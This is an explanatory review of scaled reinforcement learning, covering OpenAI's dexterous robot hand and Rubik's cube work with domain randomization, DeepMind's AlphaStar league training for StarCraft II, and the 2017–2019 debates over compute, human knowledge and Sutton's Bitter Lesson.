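Domain randomization trains the policy in many slightly different simulators instead of one. A policy that works across a wide range of friction should also work on the real hand if the real friction lies within that range. Other researchers had already used this method for drones and simpler robots. At the start of each episode, OpenAI's program drew new physical properties and kept them fixed until the episode ended:

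| Property | Random range |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 times the original value |
| Masses of the object and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Damping of the joints | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times |

The team also varied gravity and the joint limits, and added effects the simulator did not model, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, small random pushes and tracking markers that briefly froze. They did not use sensors that would have been hard to simulate, such as the fingertips' touch sensors, which also respond to air pressure and temperature.

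OpenAI trained a network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three camera views, using only artificial images with random lighting, textures and camera positions. It later measured the effect of this randomization on the equivalent network in its Rubik's cube project. Without randomization, that network's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images.

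### Memory and adaptation

No single way of moving the fingers suits every combination of weight, friction and motor strength. But these properties stay the same during an episode, so a policy with memory can infer them from what happens and adjust. OpenAI therefore used an LSTM, as in Dota. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell in 80% of cases from the LSTM's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In a simulator with no randomization, a policy without memory learned as quickly as one with memory and performed as well, which suggests that memory helped because the physics varied.

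At each step, the reward was the reduction in the angle d between the block's orientation and the target:

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

The policy got feedback at every step, based on how far the block had turned toward or away from the target orientation. Turning it from 1.6 radians away to 0.4 earned 1.2 in total, ignoring the discount, and rocking it back and forth earned no net reward. Reaching a target earned another 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

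The critic could use exact information from the simulator, such as the joints' speeds, because it was not needed on the real hand.

### Training and results with the block

Andrychowicz and colleagues used the Dota team's implementation of PPO on Rapid without modification. Running on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, the system produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Learning to turn the block took about three years of experience (1.5 hours of training) in a single fixed simulator and about 100 years (50 hours) with all the randomization. Most of the compute therefore went into making the policy robust rather than learning the basic skill.

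The full system reached 20 consecutive successes in simulation about 5.5 times faster than a system with an eighth of the processors, GPUs and batch size. Larger batches gave a much smaller speed-up in early Dota training.

On the real hand, each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over a target or achieved 50 successes. The ten trials with the main policy scored 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1, with a median of 13. In simulation the median was 50. The team also tested policies trained without parts of the method:

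| Training | Median successes on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Full method | 13 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 |
| No random physical properties | 2 |
| No added effects such as delays and motor slack | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |
| No memory in the policy | 3.5 |
| No memory in the policy or critic | 3 |

With only ten trials each, the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance. The larger drops without randomization are more convincing because the team alternated between those policies on the same hand. It tested the policies without memory at other times, and that comparison is less reliable because the hand often broke and repairs could change how it behaved.

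When cameras replaced the tracking markers on the block, the median number of consecutive rotations fell only to 11.5. An eight-sided prism was harder, with a median of 5 after additional training, and the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere.

Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that, "contrary to a common belief, contemporary deep RL algorithms" could solve complex real-world robotics problems that methods without learning could not. The experiments support this for one difficult task. PPO and domain randomization were already public, but the ablations show that running PPO for longer in an ordinary simulator would not have been enough.

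### Automatic domain randomization

The 2018 ranges had taken months to tune by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which chooses the ranges during training. ADR starts with a single simulator, based on measurements of the real hand, and varies the conditions more as the policy improves.

Suppose gravity varies between 9 and 11 m/s². In some episodes, ADR sets gravity to exactly 11, draws all the other properties at random and counts the policy's successes. Once it has enough results, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the upper threshold, ADR raises the limit slightly, perhaps to 11.1. If the average is below the lower threshold, ADR reduces the limit. Otherwise the limit stays the same. ADR adjusts both ends of every range this way. By the end of training,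 gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the block's size varied by about 16% in each direction, compared with 5% in 2018.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall amount of randomization with

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big)$$

where d is the number of properties and the two φs are the upper and lower ends of each range. Doubling every range adds log 2, or about 0.69. The largest ADR run on the block reached 0.393, against at most −0.348 for the hand-tuned ranges, so its ranges were on average at least twice as wide.

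The team tested ADR on the block first, again with ten real trials per policy:

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-tuned ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
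| Largest ADR run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The 2018 policy did much worse in 2019, probably because the team had modified the hand and the simulator. The third and fourth policies trained for about 14 days on the same amount of hardware and differed only in how OpenAI chose the ranges, so ADR, not more compute, raised the median from 1 to 11.5. The largest run trained for longer on more hardware and did better still.

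ADR also made learning faster. New policies trained from scratch improved more slowly when the team fixed the ranges at values ADR had reached, and they improved slowest with the widest ranges. ADR changes only the training data, so the learning rule was still PPO. But ADR was a new method that mattered a great deal, so the project was more than a standard algorithm with more compute.

### Success rates on the Rubik's cube

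A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed which faces of the Rubik's cube to turn. The hand learned through RL only how to carry out the moves. It either turned the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores. It used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as for the block in 2018 and over a quarter of OpenAI Five's total. The team kept changing the simulator, the network and the settings as training went on. After each change to the network, it trained the new network to imitate the old one to avoid starting again.

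For the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it because the same moves are needed in reverse. The full sequence had 26 face turns and 17 flips, and Akkaya and colleagues counted 22 of these 43 steps as half. Nearly every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The cameras always estimated the cube's position, but in most tests a modified cube with built-in sensors reported the angles of its faces:

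| Policy | Mean steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, best long run | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, best long run, no sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best success rate for the full sequence was 20%, or two trials out of ten. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) was not enough without long training, but the effect of scale is hard to separate from that of the team's other changes during those months.

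Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy adapted during a trial. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, flips became slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, the policy failed more often at first and then gradually less. Its parameters stayed fixed, so the adaptation came from its memory. On the real hand, the policy could still make some moves with two fingers tied together or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the team didn't measure success rates under these conditions.

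### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI research, called the work impressive but OpenAI's presentation of it misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports his objections: the hand had not learned how to solve the cube, it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, and OpenAI had modified both the hand and the cube. He also objected that the skill hadn't been shown to carry over to other objects. Marcus suggested a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

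OpenAI's paper did state that a solver chose the moves and that the difficulty lay in sensing and control. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI* argued that controlling the hand was the more impressive achievement, since ordinary software can solve the puzzle. The objection is a fair criticism of the headline, but it does little to diminish the robotics.

Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, replied that the system also worked without sensors in the cube, though less well. When Marcus said that its success rate on full scrambles was zero without them, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary", according to Wiltz. Marcus was right about the published tests, in which none of the ten trials succeeded. The true rate might have been above zero, since a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time.

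### The end of OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, and the news became public the following July. In a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba said a lack of data had held robotics back. The team had expected to get very far with RL and data it generated itself. He had since come to believe that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of existing data such as text, was a far more efficient way to make a model capable. Robotics had no comparable data, and he thought the video models that might help needed much more compute than text models. He still believed in the team's approach and said a robotics company would probably have continued.

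A spokesperson gave a related reason in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* and said that other work, such as RL from human feedback, was producing faster progress. The closure shows that Zaremba no longer thought RL in simulation was the best route to general AI, even after it had produced his team's main results. This doesn't mean the hand had reached the limit of what RL could do.

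### Cheaper simulators and later hands

Training a simulated hand soon took much less time and hardware. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) ran both the physics and the neural networks on a GPU, which avoided slow data transfers to and from ordinary processors. With PPO and one A100 GPU, it reached 37 consecutive successes at block turning in about six hours. OpenAI's 2018 system had needed about 17 hours with 6,144 processor cores and eight older GPUs.

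The comparison covers only simulation, and the tasks differed slightly. Makoviychuk and colleagues left out action delays and motor slack. OpenAI had simulated both, along with other effects, and a policy trained without this group of effects managed a median of only 2 successful rotations on the real hand. The newer result shows that OpenAI needed much of its hardware because its simulator was slow, but it doesn't show that one GPU could have trained a policy for the real hand. *DeXtreme*, by Handa and colleagues (2022), later added ADR to Isaac Gym and transferred in-hand manipulation to a real robot.

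Later work also addressed Marcus's point about other objects, at least in simulation. Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021), in *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, used PPO to train a simulated Shadow Hand on more than 2,000 shapes. With the hand facing upwards and the physics randomized, the policy succeeded in 88% of attempts without any information about the object's shape. It often threw the object into the air with a spin and caught it at the right moment.

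In 2026, researchers still use these methods but often add human data, which OpenAI did not use for its hand. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses human hand postures to guide exploration and trains a four-fingered hand with ADR on the cube task from *DeXtreme*. After two billion simulated frames, the hand averaged 12.3 consecutive successes in simulation. Restricting it to combinations of human postures worked poorly, perhaps because turning a large cube requires unusual finger positions. *DexWeave* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts recordings of people handling objects into movements for a humanoid robot, then uses PPO to train a policy that controls the robot's body and hands together. The policies work on a physical robot, but each new movement requires its own policy. Training in simulation can produce skilled movements on real hands, but none of these projects has shown a single policy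 performing many different tasks on a real hand.

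## AlphaStar in StarCraft II, 2019

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is a weaker example than OpenAI Five of running an existing algorithm with more compute. It first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 games, then trained by RL with a partly new learning rule. During RL it played against a population of opponents, some of them trained to find its weaknesses.

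In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. They can see enemy units only near their own units, so they have to scout. AlphaStar's games lasted about ten minutes and took thousands of actions. For each action, it had about 10²⁶ possible choices, which covered what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again.

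*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2017) introduced a research version of the game and tested standard deep RL agents on it. The agents reached novice level on small exercises but made no significant progress on the full game.

### Imitating human replays

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained one network per race to predict human actions in replays from the top 22% of players. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning replays from much higher-rated players, which raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" AI from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. On Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system, these networks were already better than 84% of human players.

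RL could then have made the agent's play narrower. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often if it builds air units, until it also learns to control them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build air units and use them well. DeepMind used the human data in two more ways to keep the agent from abandoning such strategies.

AlphaStar's network takes an input called z, which summarizes a human game. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings in order (the build order), along with everything the player built or researched during the game. During RL, the main agents sometimes received a z from a random human game and earned extra reward for following it. For the build order, this reward depended on the edit distance, which is the fewest changes needed to turn one list into another. If z lists worker, worker, barracks, worker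 and the agent builds worker, barracks, worker, the distance is 1. In other games the agent got no z and chose its own strategy, as it later did on Battle.net.

The other was a penalty, applied throughout RL, for differing from the imitation network. It was zero when the agent gave each action the same probability as the imitation network did, and it grew as their probabilities diverged. An agent could still learn to play differently from humans, but only if doing so won enough games to outweigh the penalty.

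### Upgoing policy updates

The match reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount. AlphaStar learned with an actor-critic method from data that was often out of date. It corrected for this in the policy updates with V-trace, which DeepMind had introduced with IMPALA, but left the critic's updates uncorrected. Different StarCraft commands can have the same effect, so a command's probability can change a lot while the agent's behaviour hardly changes, and correcting for every such change wastes useful data.

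DeepMind also added a new rule, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which replaces the usual return with

$$G^U_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AlphaStar estimates Q, the value of the next action, as that action's reward plus the critic's value for the resulting state. The sum stops just before the first action whose Q is lower than the critic's estimate for the state in which it is taken.

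Suppose the critic values four successive states at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with no rewards in between. The first two actions improved the position and the third was a mistake. An ordinary three-step estimate gives the first action an advantage of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. UPGO stops before the mistake and gives the first action an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a good action gets full credit even if the agent later makes a mistake.

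### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game against it, while rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.25. The next version therefore learns to play only paper, the one after that only scissors, then only rock, then paper again. From scissors onwards, each version wins every game against the previous one. These wins don't show overall progress, because the rock version loses every game to the paper version from two steps earlier.

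Fictitious self-play avoids this by training the agent against all its past versions equally. If the pool contains one player that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, paper scores 0.5 a game on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent keeps playing paper for now. As the pool grows, its mix of moves approaches one third each, which no strategy can beat on average.

According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), self-play assumes that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, but cycles often arise in games such as poker and StarCraft. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that self-play provably converges in two-sided games where players see everything, such as Go, but can cycle when some information is hidden. However, hidden information doesn't always require a more complicated method, since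 OpenAI Five did without one in Dota, which also hides much of the map.

### The league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. It wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time, and a rare strategy that exploits the agent counts for very little in the average. AlphaStar instead chose past opponents by how hard they were to beat. Agent A meets opponent B, out of a set of candidates C, with probability

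$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

By default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly for larger p. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about equal strength, which helps an agent that is losing nearly all its games. With three possible opponents and p = 2, the probabilities are:

| A's chance of winning | Equal sampling | Hardest first | Closest in strength |
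|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 23% |

The league had 12 agents in training, plus a growing pool of frozen copies:

| Type | Number | Opponents | Copy joins the pool | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole pool, 15% past exploiters and main agents they can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
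| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiters | 6 | The whole pool | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, even with a strategy that any other player could easily stop. Once a copy of it is in the pool, the main agents have to learn a defence. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the pool can handle.

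Afterwards, the team counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in the pool, defined as three players who each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, so the main agents mostly improved without cycling.

### Training time and results against humans

The final league trained 12 agents for 44 days. Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs and played 16,000 games at once, for a total of 384 TPUs and 192,000 simultaneous games. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three quarters of these resources went into producing opponents. Berner and colleagues wrote that concurrent work, including work on StarCraft, had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of OpenAI Five.

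DeepMind's January post *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that an earlier version had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. Each agent had trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs and experienced up to 200 years of play. The matches took place in December 2018, on one map and with Protoss only. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, while TLO usually played Zerg. MaNa then won an exhibition game against a prototype that had trained for only seven days and, like a human, had to move a camera around the map.

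The final version played all three races anonymously on Battle.net, with a camera and a limit on its rate of actions. DeepMind published the results in October 2019:

| Race | Rating | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Up to about 180 players on that server alone could still have been better. Using the same method, Vinyals and colleagues put TLO's rating at 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. AlphaStar had reached professional level, but unlike OpenAI Five it had not beaten the world champions.

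### Ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a smaller setup, with Protoss only, one map and 10 billion steps of training. They measured Elo against a fixed set of test agents. A program that did nothing got 0, the built-in "very easy" AI 418 and the elite AI 603. For human data, the results were:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
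| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| Same, with the penalty for differing from it | 1,400 |
| Same, with z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the very easy AI. Human data was useful during RL as well as for initialization. RL from the imitation network added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent close to human play. Using the penalty and z to keep it close added another 520.

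DeepMind wrote in its October post that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. The experiment was too short to quite show this. Its 10 billion steps would take an agent two to five days at the main run's speed, depending on whether reused data counts. An agent without human data might have done much better with far more compute, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

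Two further experiments changed the opponents:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

| League | Elo of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
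| With league exploiters too | 1,824 |

Plain self-play did almost as well as the best mixture on Elo, but its agents lost the ability to beat some earlier versions. The full league was 284 Elo points stronger than main agents alone. It was also harder to exploit, and its score rose from 6% to 62% on a measure of how one population does against another when each uses its best mixture of players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the extra agent types greatly increase the computation needed, so the methods compared did not use equal compute.

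To test the learning rule, the team trained agents against fixed opponents. Agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games. Changing how the critic learned raised the win rate to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. The critic could see the opponent's side of the game during training, and without that view the win rate was 22%.

The network's design mattered even for pure imitation. A basic network never beat the elite AI. The win rate rose to 7% when the network could choose when to act next, to 36% with a component for selecting individual units, to 71% with a transformer for processing the list of units, and to 87% with connections between that list and the map. Removing the limit on actions per minute lowered Elo from 1,540 to 1,392, perhaps because the agent spent more effort on fine control than on strategy.

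### Comparison with OpenAI Five

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Random network | Imitation of human replays |
| Policy updates | PPO | V-trace and UPGO |
| Opponents | Current version 80%, past versions 20% | League with exploiters |
| Reward | Winning, plus gold, kills and other hand-chosen events | Winning, plus sometimes following a human build order |
| Parameters | 159 million | 139 million |

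Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five used neither human replays nor a league, but both projects gave their agents human knowledge of the game. OpenAI built it into the rewards and scripts, while DeepMind took it from replays. StarCraft and Dota also differ too much for the two results to show that only StarCraft needed a league.

DeepMind had already published V-trace, so it counts as a standard algorithm, but UPGO was new. League training decides whom the agents play, so it isn't a learning rule in the same sense, but it was also new and made a large difference. AlphaStar is therefore stronger evidence that RL scales to very complicated games than that existing methods were enough.

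### Later StarCraft agents

Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to get similar results with much less compute. In *TStarBot-X*, they used 144 GPUs for 57 days to train an agent that played only Zerg, on one map. Their training run generated new experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

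TStarBot-X made further progress by adding new methods. Some exploiters started from imitation networks trained on particular human strategies, so the league was varied from the beginning. The main agent learned simple facts from hand-written rules, such as which building to make after seeing enemy air units. Late in training, a penalty kept each agent close to its version from about 12 hours earlier. The final agents beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The two Masters had to play Zerg, which wasn't their usual race, so those scores probably overstate the agent's strength.

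Han and colleagues saved compute but still used 309,571 human replays. Their failed attempt to copy AlphaStar's league suggests that the league depended on its scale, although their network was also seven times smaller and their imitation agent was weaker. They also replaced V-trace with PPO, keeping UPGO, and found little difference over five days of training. If that holds at full scale, DeepMind could have used PPO, OpenAI's standard algorithm, for that part of AlphaStar.

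*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used still less compute to train a single network, first by imitation and then by RL. RL improved the agent in all three experiments, but the agent could compete with only some of the built-in AIs.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave language models an empty file and access to StarCraft II, and let them write and test a program that then plays without the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play against the hardest built-in AI, which cheats, and they won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games respectively. The method used no human replays and no RL on the game, though the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, possibly including advice on StarCraft. Huang and Xiao tested the programs only against built-in AIs, so the results don't show how they would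 do against Grandmasters.

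## How researchers read the results, 2017 to 2019

The claim that scale was the bottleneck can mean that better AI needs far more compute, or that it needs more compute and no new algorithms. OpenAI was asking Microsoft for more compute in 2017, but it didn't publicly claim that existing algorithms were good enough until June 2018. DeepMind's researchers, who used even more compute on AlphaGo Zero, drew a lesson about human knowledge instead.

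### OpenAI in 2017 and 2018

When OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot beat Dendi in August 2017, OpenAI's leaders talked mostly about how hard and general the task was. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, called the bot a step towards more general systems that could learn messy real-world tasks such as surgery, GeekWire reported. Elon Musk, another co-founder, wrote on Twitter that the game was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go" (Fortune, 2017). Musk's comparison is fair for the full game, but the bot had played only the much simpler one-on-one version.

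OpenAI's leaders were also privately looking for hardware. According to a court document quoted by PC Gamer, Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing power for the Dota project, and Nadella agreed. A few weeks after the win, OpenAI's Sam Altman emailed Nadella to propose "a big partnership on the next phase", the five-player game. PC Gamer, which published the email, reports that Microsoft executives were nervous about the deal. OpenAI's leaders evidently expected the full game to take a lot of compute, but the email doesn't show whether they also expected PPO to be enough.

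The clearest record of a change of mind is the June 2018 post on OpenAI Five, in which OpenAI said it had expected to need fundamental advances. Brockman told Quartz that "as long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time". A member of the team went further on Hacker News, comparing the result to the history of deep learning, in which existing algorithms had solved otherwise unsolvable problems when run at large scale. The researcher thought there was now a practical path to solving any very hard problem that has a simulator, but added that nobody had yet proven this in real-world domains.

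Some outsiders read the result the same way. The pseudonymous writer gwern called OpenAI Five's method incredibly simple. He estimated that a 19-day training run cost about $1.1 million and concluded that PPO could learn long-range planning with enough "brute force". Another reader in the same discussion was disappointed that OpenAI had used only brute force, and suspected that the shaped rewards explained most of the bot's success. gwern replied that the one-on-one bot had also learned fairly well from wins and losses alone. This was a good answer for the one-on-one game, but OpenAI had not yet published a similar test on the five-player game.

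Another comment in that discussion suggests that the team itself gave the setup some credit. A reader summarized a correction by a user called ilyasut, presumably OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. As the reader understood it, noise in the gradient grows exponentially with the difficulty of exploration, and the team had controlled it with self-play and shaped rewards. If so, the claim about "existing algorithms at scale" applied to a problem that OpenAI had made easier to learn.

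### The compute trend

OpenAI published *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, on 16 May 2018, almost six weeks before the Dota post. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, with AlphaGo Zero at the top of the trend.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period, according to OpenAI. Specialized chips account for part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay for them.

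Amodei and Hernandez wrote that within many domains "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance", and that compute often complements better algorithms. They added that using a lot of compute sometimes only exposes the algorithms' shortcomings. Their chart doesn't show how much compute helps, because it plots compute over time and doesn't measure performance. They also chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. A huge training run that failed would probably not have become well known enough to be included.

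Some important results didn't need much compute. OpenAI lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, now the standard design for language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. By Carey's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much.

The trend also gave some people a reason to expect slower progress later. Carey argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. If the figure was $5 million, tenfold annual growth would push the cost of that hardware past the world's annual hardware budget of $1 trillion in a little over five years, unless chips got cheaper.

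*On AI and Compute* discusses a related argument by Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if past progress took far more compute than people had realized, better algorithms probably contributed less than they had thought. Progress should then slow when compute stops growing. The essay's author mostly agrees about algorithms, but thinks people might also have underestimated how much AI had improved. The author also asks what would happen if AI systems used more compute than a human brain before the trend ended.

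### Whether to build in human knowledge

DeepMind's researchers described AlphaGo Zero as a success for learning without human examples. In their paper's conclusions, which Marcus (2018) quotes in full in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that "a pure reinforcement learning approach is fully feasible" even in the hardest domains, with no knowledge beyond the basic rules. They reported that this approach took only a few more hours than training on human games and produced a much stronger player. The conclusions don't mention compute. DeepMind's StarCraft results two years later were evidence against learning without human examples, since AlphaStar depended heavily on human replays.

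Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argued in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation have always worked best in the end. Researchers usually work as if the amount of compute were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge of a problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. But compute keeps getting cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, a method that can use the extra compute overtakes one that relies on what its designers know.

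Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and many were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. About twenty years after the chess match, programs that combined large-scale search with learning from self-play made this work irrelevant, or worse. Sutton thought that speech recognition and computer vision had followed the same pattern. He concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for finding knowledge, and that search and learning seem to scale without limit.

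Sutton's lesson differs from OpenAI's claim. Sutton contrasts general methods with methods built on human knowledge, while OpenAI contrasted existing algorithms with new ones. A new algorithm that makes better use of compute, as UCT did in Go, is consistent with Sutton's lesson.

Sutton's lesson is hard to test quickly. He accepts that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so AlphaStar's dependence on human replays doesn't contradict him. That dependence would count against him only if programs without such data still hadn't caught up years later, however much compute they had.

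Gary Marcus had argued the opposite from the same Go results a year earlier. He described an agent's abilities as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except e. DeepMind had claimed that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, but its programmers had built in the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers suited to patterns that can appear anywhere on it. They had also made use of the board's symmetry. One of the paper's 17 authors was Fan Hui, the former European champion.

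Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which had no tree search and had to learn from the screen and the score. He thought the Atari agent could not have mastered Go without changes, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero did better partly because of what DeepMind had built into it. He also argued that a method that works on two-player games with fixed rules and no hidden information may well work on similar games, but that this gives little reason to expect it to understand language or form a coalition.

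Sutton's essay partly answers Marcus, although it doesn't mention him. Sutton counts tree search as one of the two general methods, not as human knowledge about Go. AlphaZero also used tree search for chess and shogi, and it didn't use the symmetry trick even in Go. But Marcus was right that the programmers supplied the rules and the board, and "tabula rasa" was an exaggeration.

OpenAI Five, which appeared five months after Marcus's paper, is harder to fit into either view. It played Dota, a game with hidden information, without tree search, so Marcus's argument that search had been vital for game playing didn't extend to it. But Marcus had also expected each kind of task to need its own built-in machinery, and that was partly true of OpenAI's work, which used shaped rewards and scripts for Dota and a randomized simulator for the robot hand.

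The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* six days after it came out. His reply, *A Better Lesson*, argued that learning from massive data moves human ingenuity into designing the network, the training procedure and the labels. Convolutional networks work well on images because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

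Brooks also thought that leaving out human knowledge made networks fragile. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Networks lack people's ability to recognize a colour under different lighting. Brooks thought that designing a training set to teach them this ability was just another way of building it in.

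Brooks's other objections concerned the resources that massive compute required. Only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution required, including human work and energy.

Sutton had already conceded part of this when he wrote that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both men were right, because hand-designed visual features had lost to learned ones but researchers still needed better ways to put knowledge into a network. The reader wrote that the difficulty was ruling out incorrect solutions without also ruling out correct ones.

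On cost, *AI and compute* supports Brooks's view more than Sutton's. Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, but most of the growth in compute behind AlphaGo Zero came from paying to use more chips. Such growth can continue for a while after Moore's law slows down, but only as long as someone thinks the results are worth the money.

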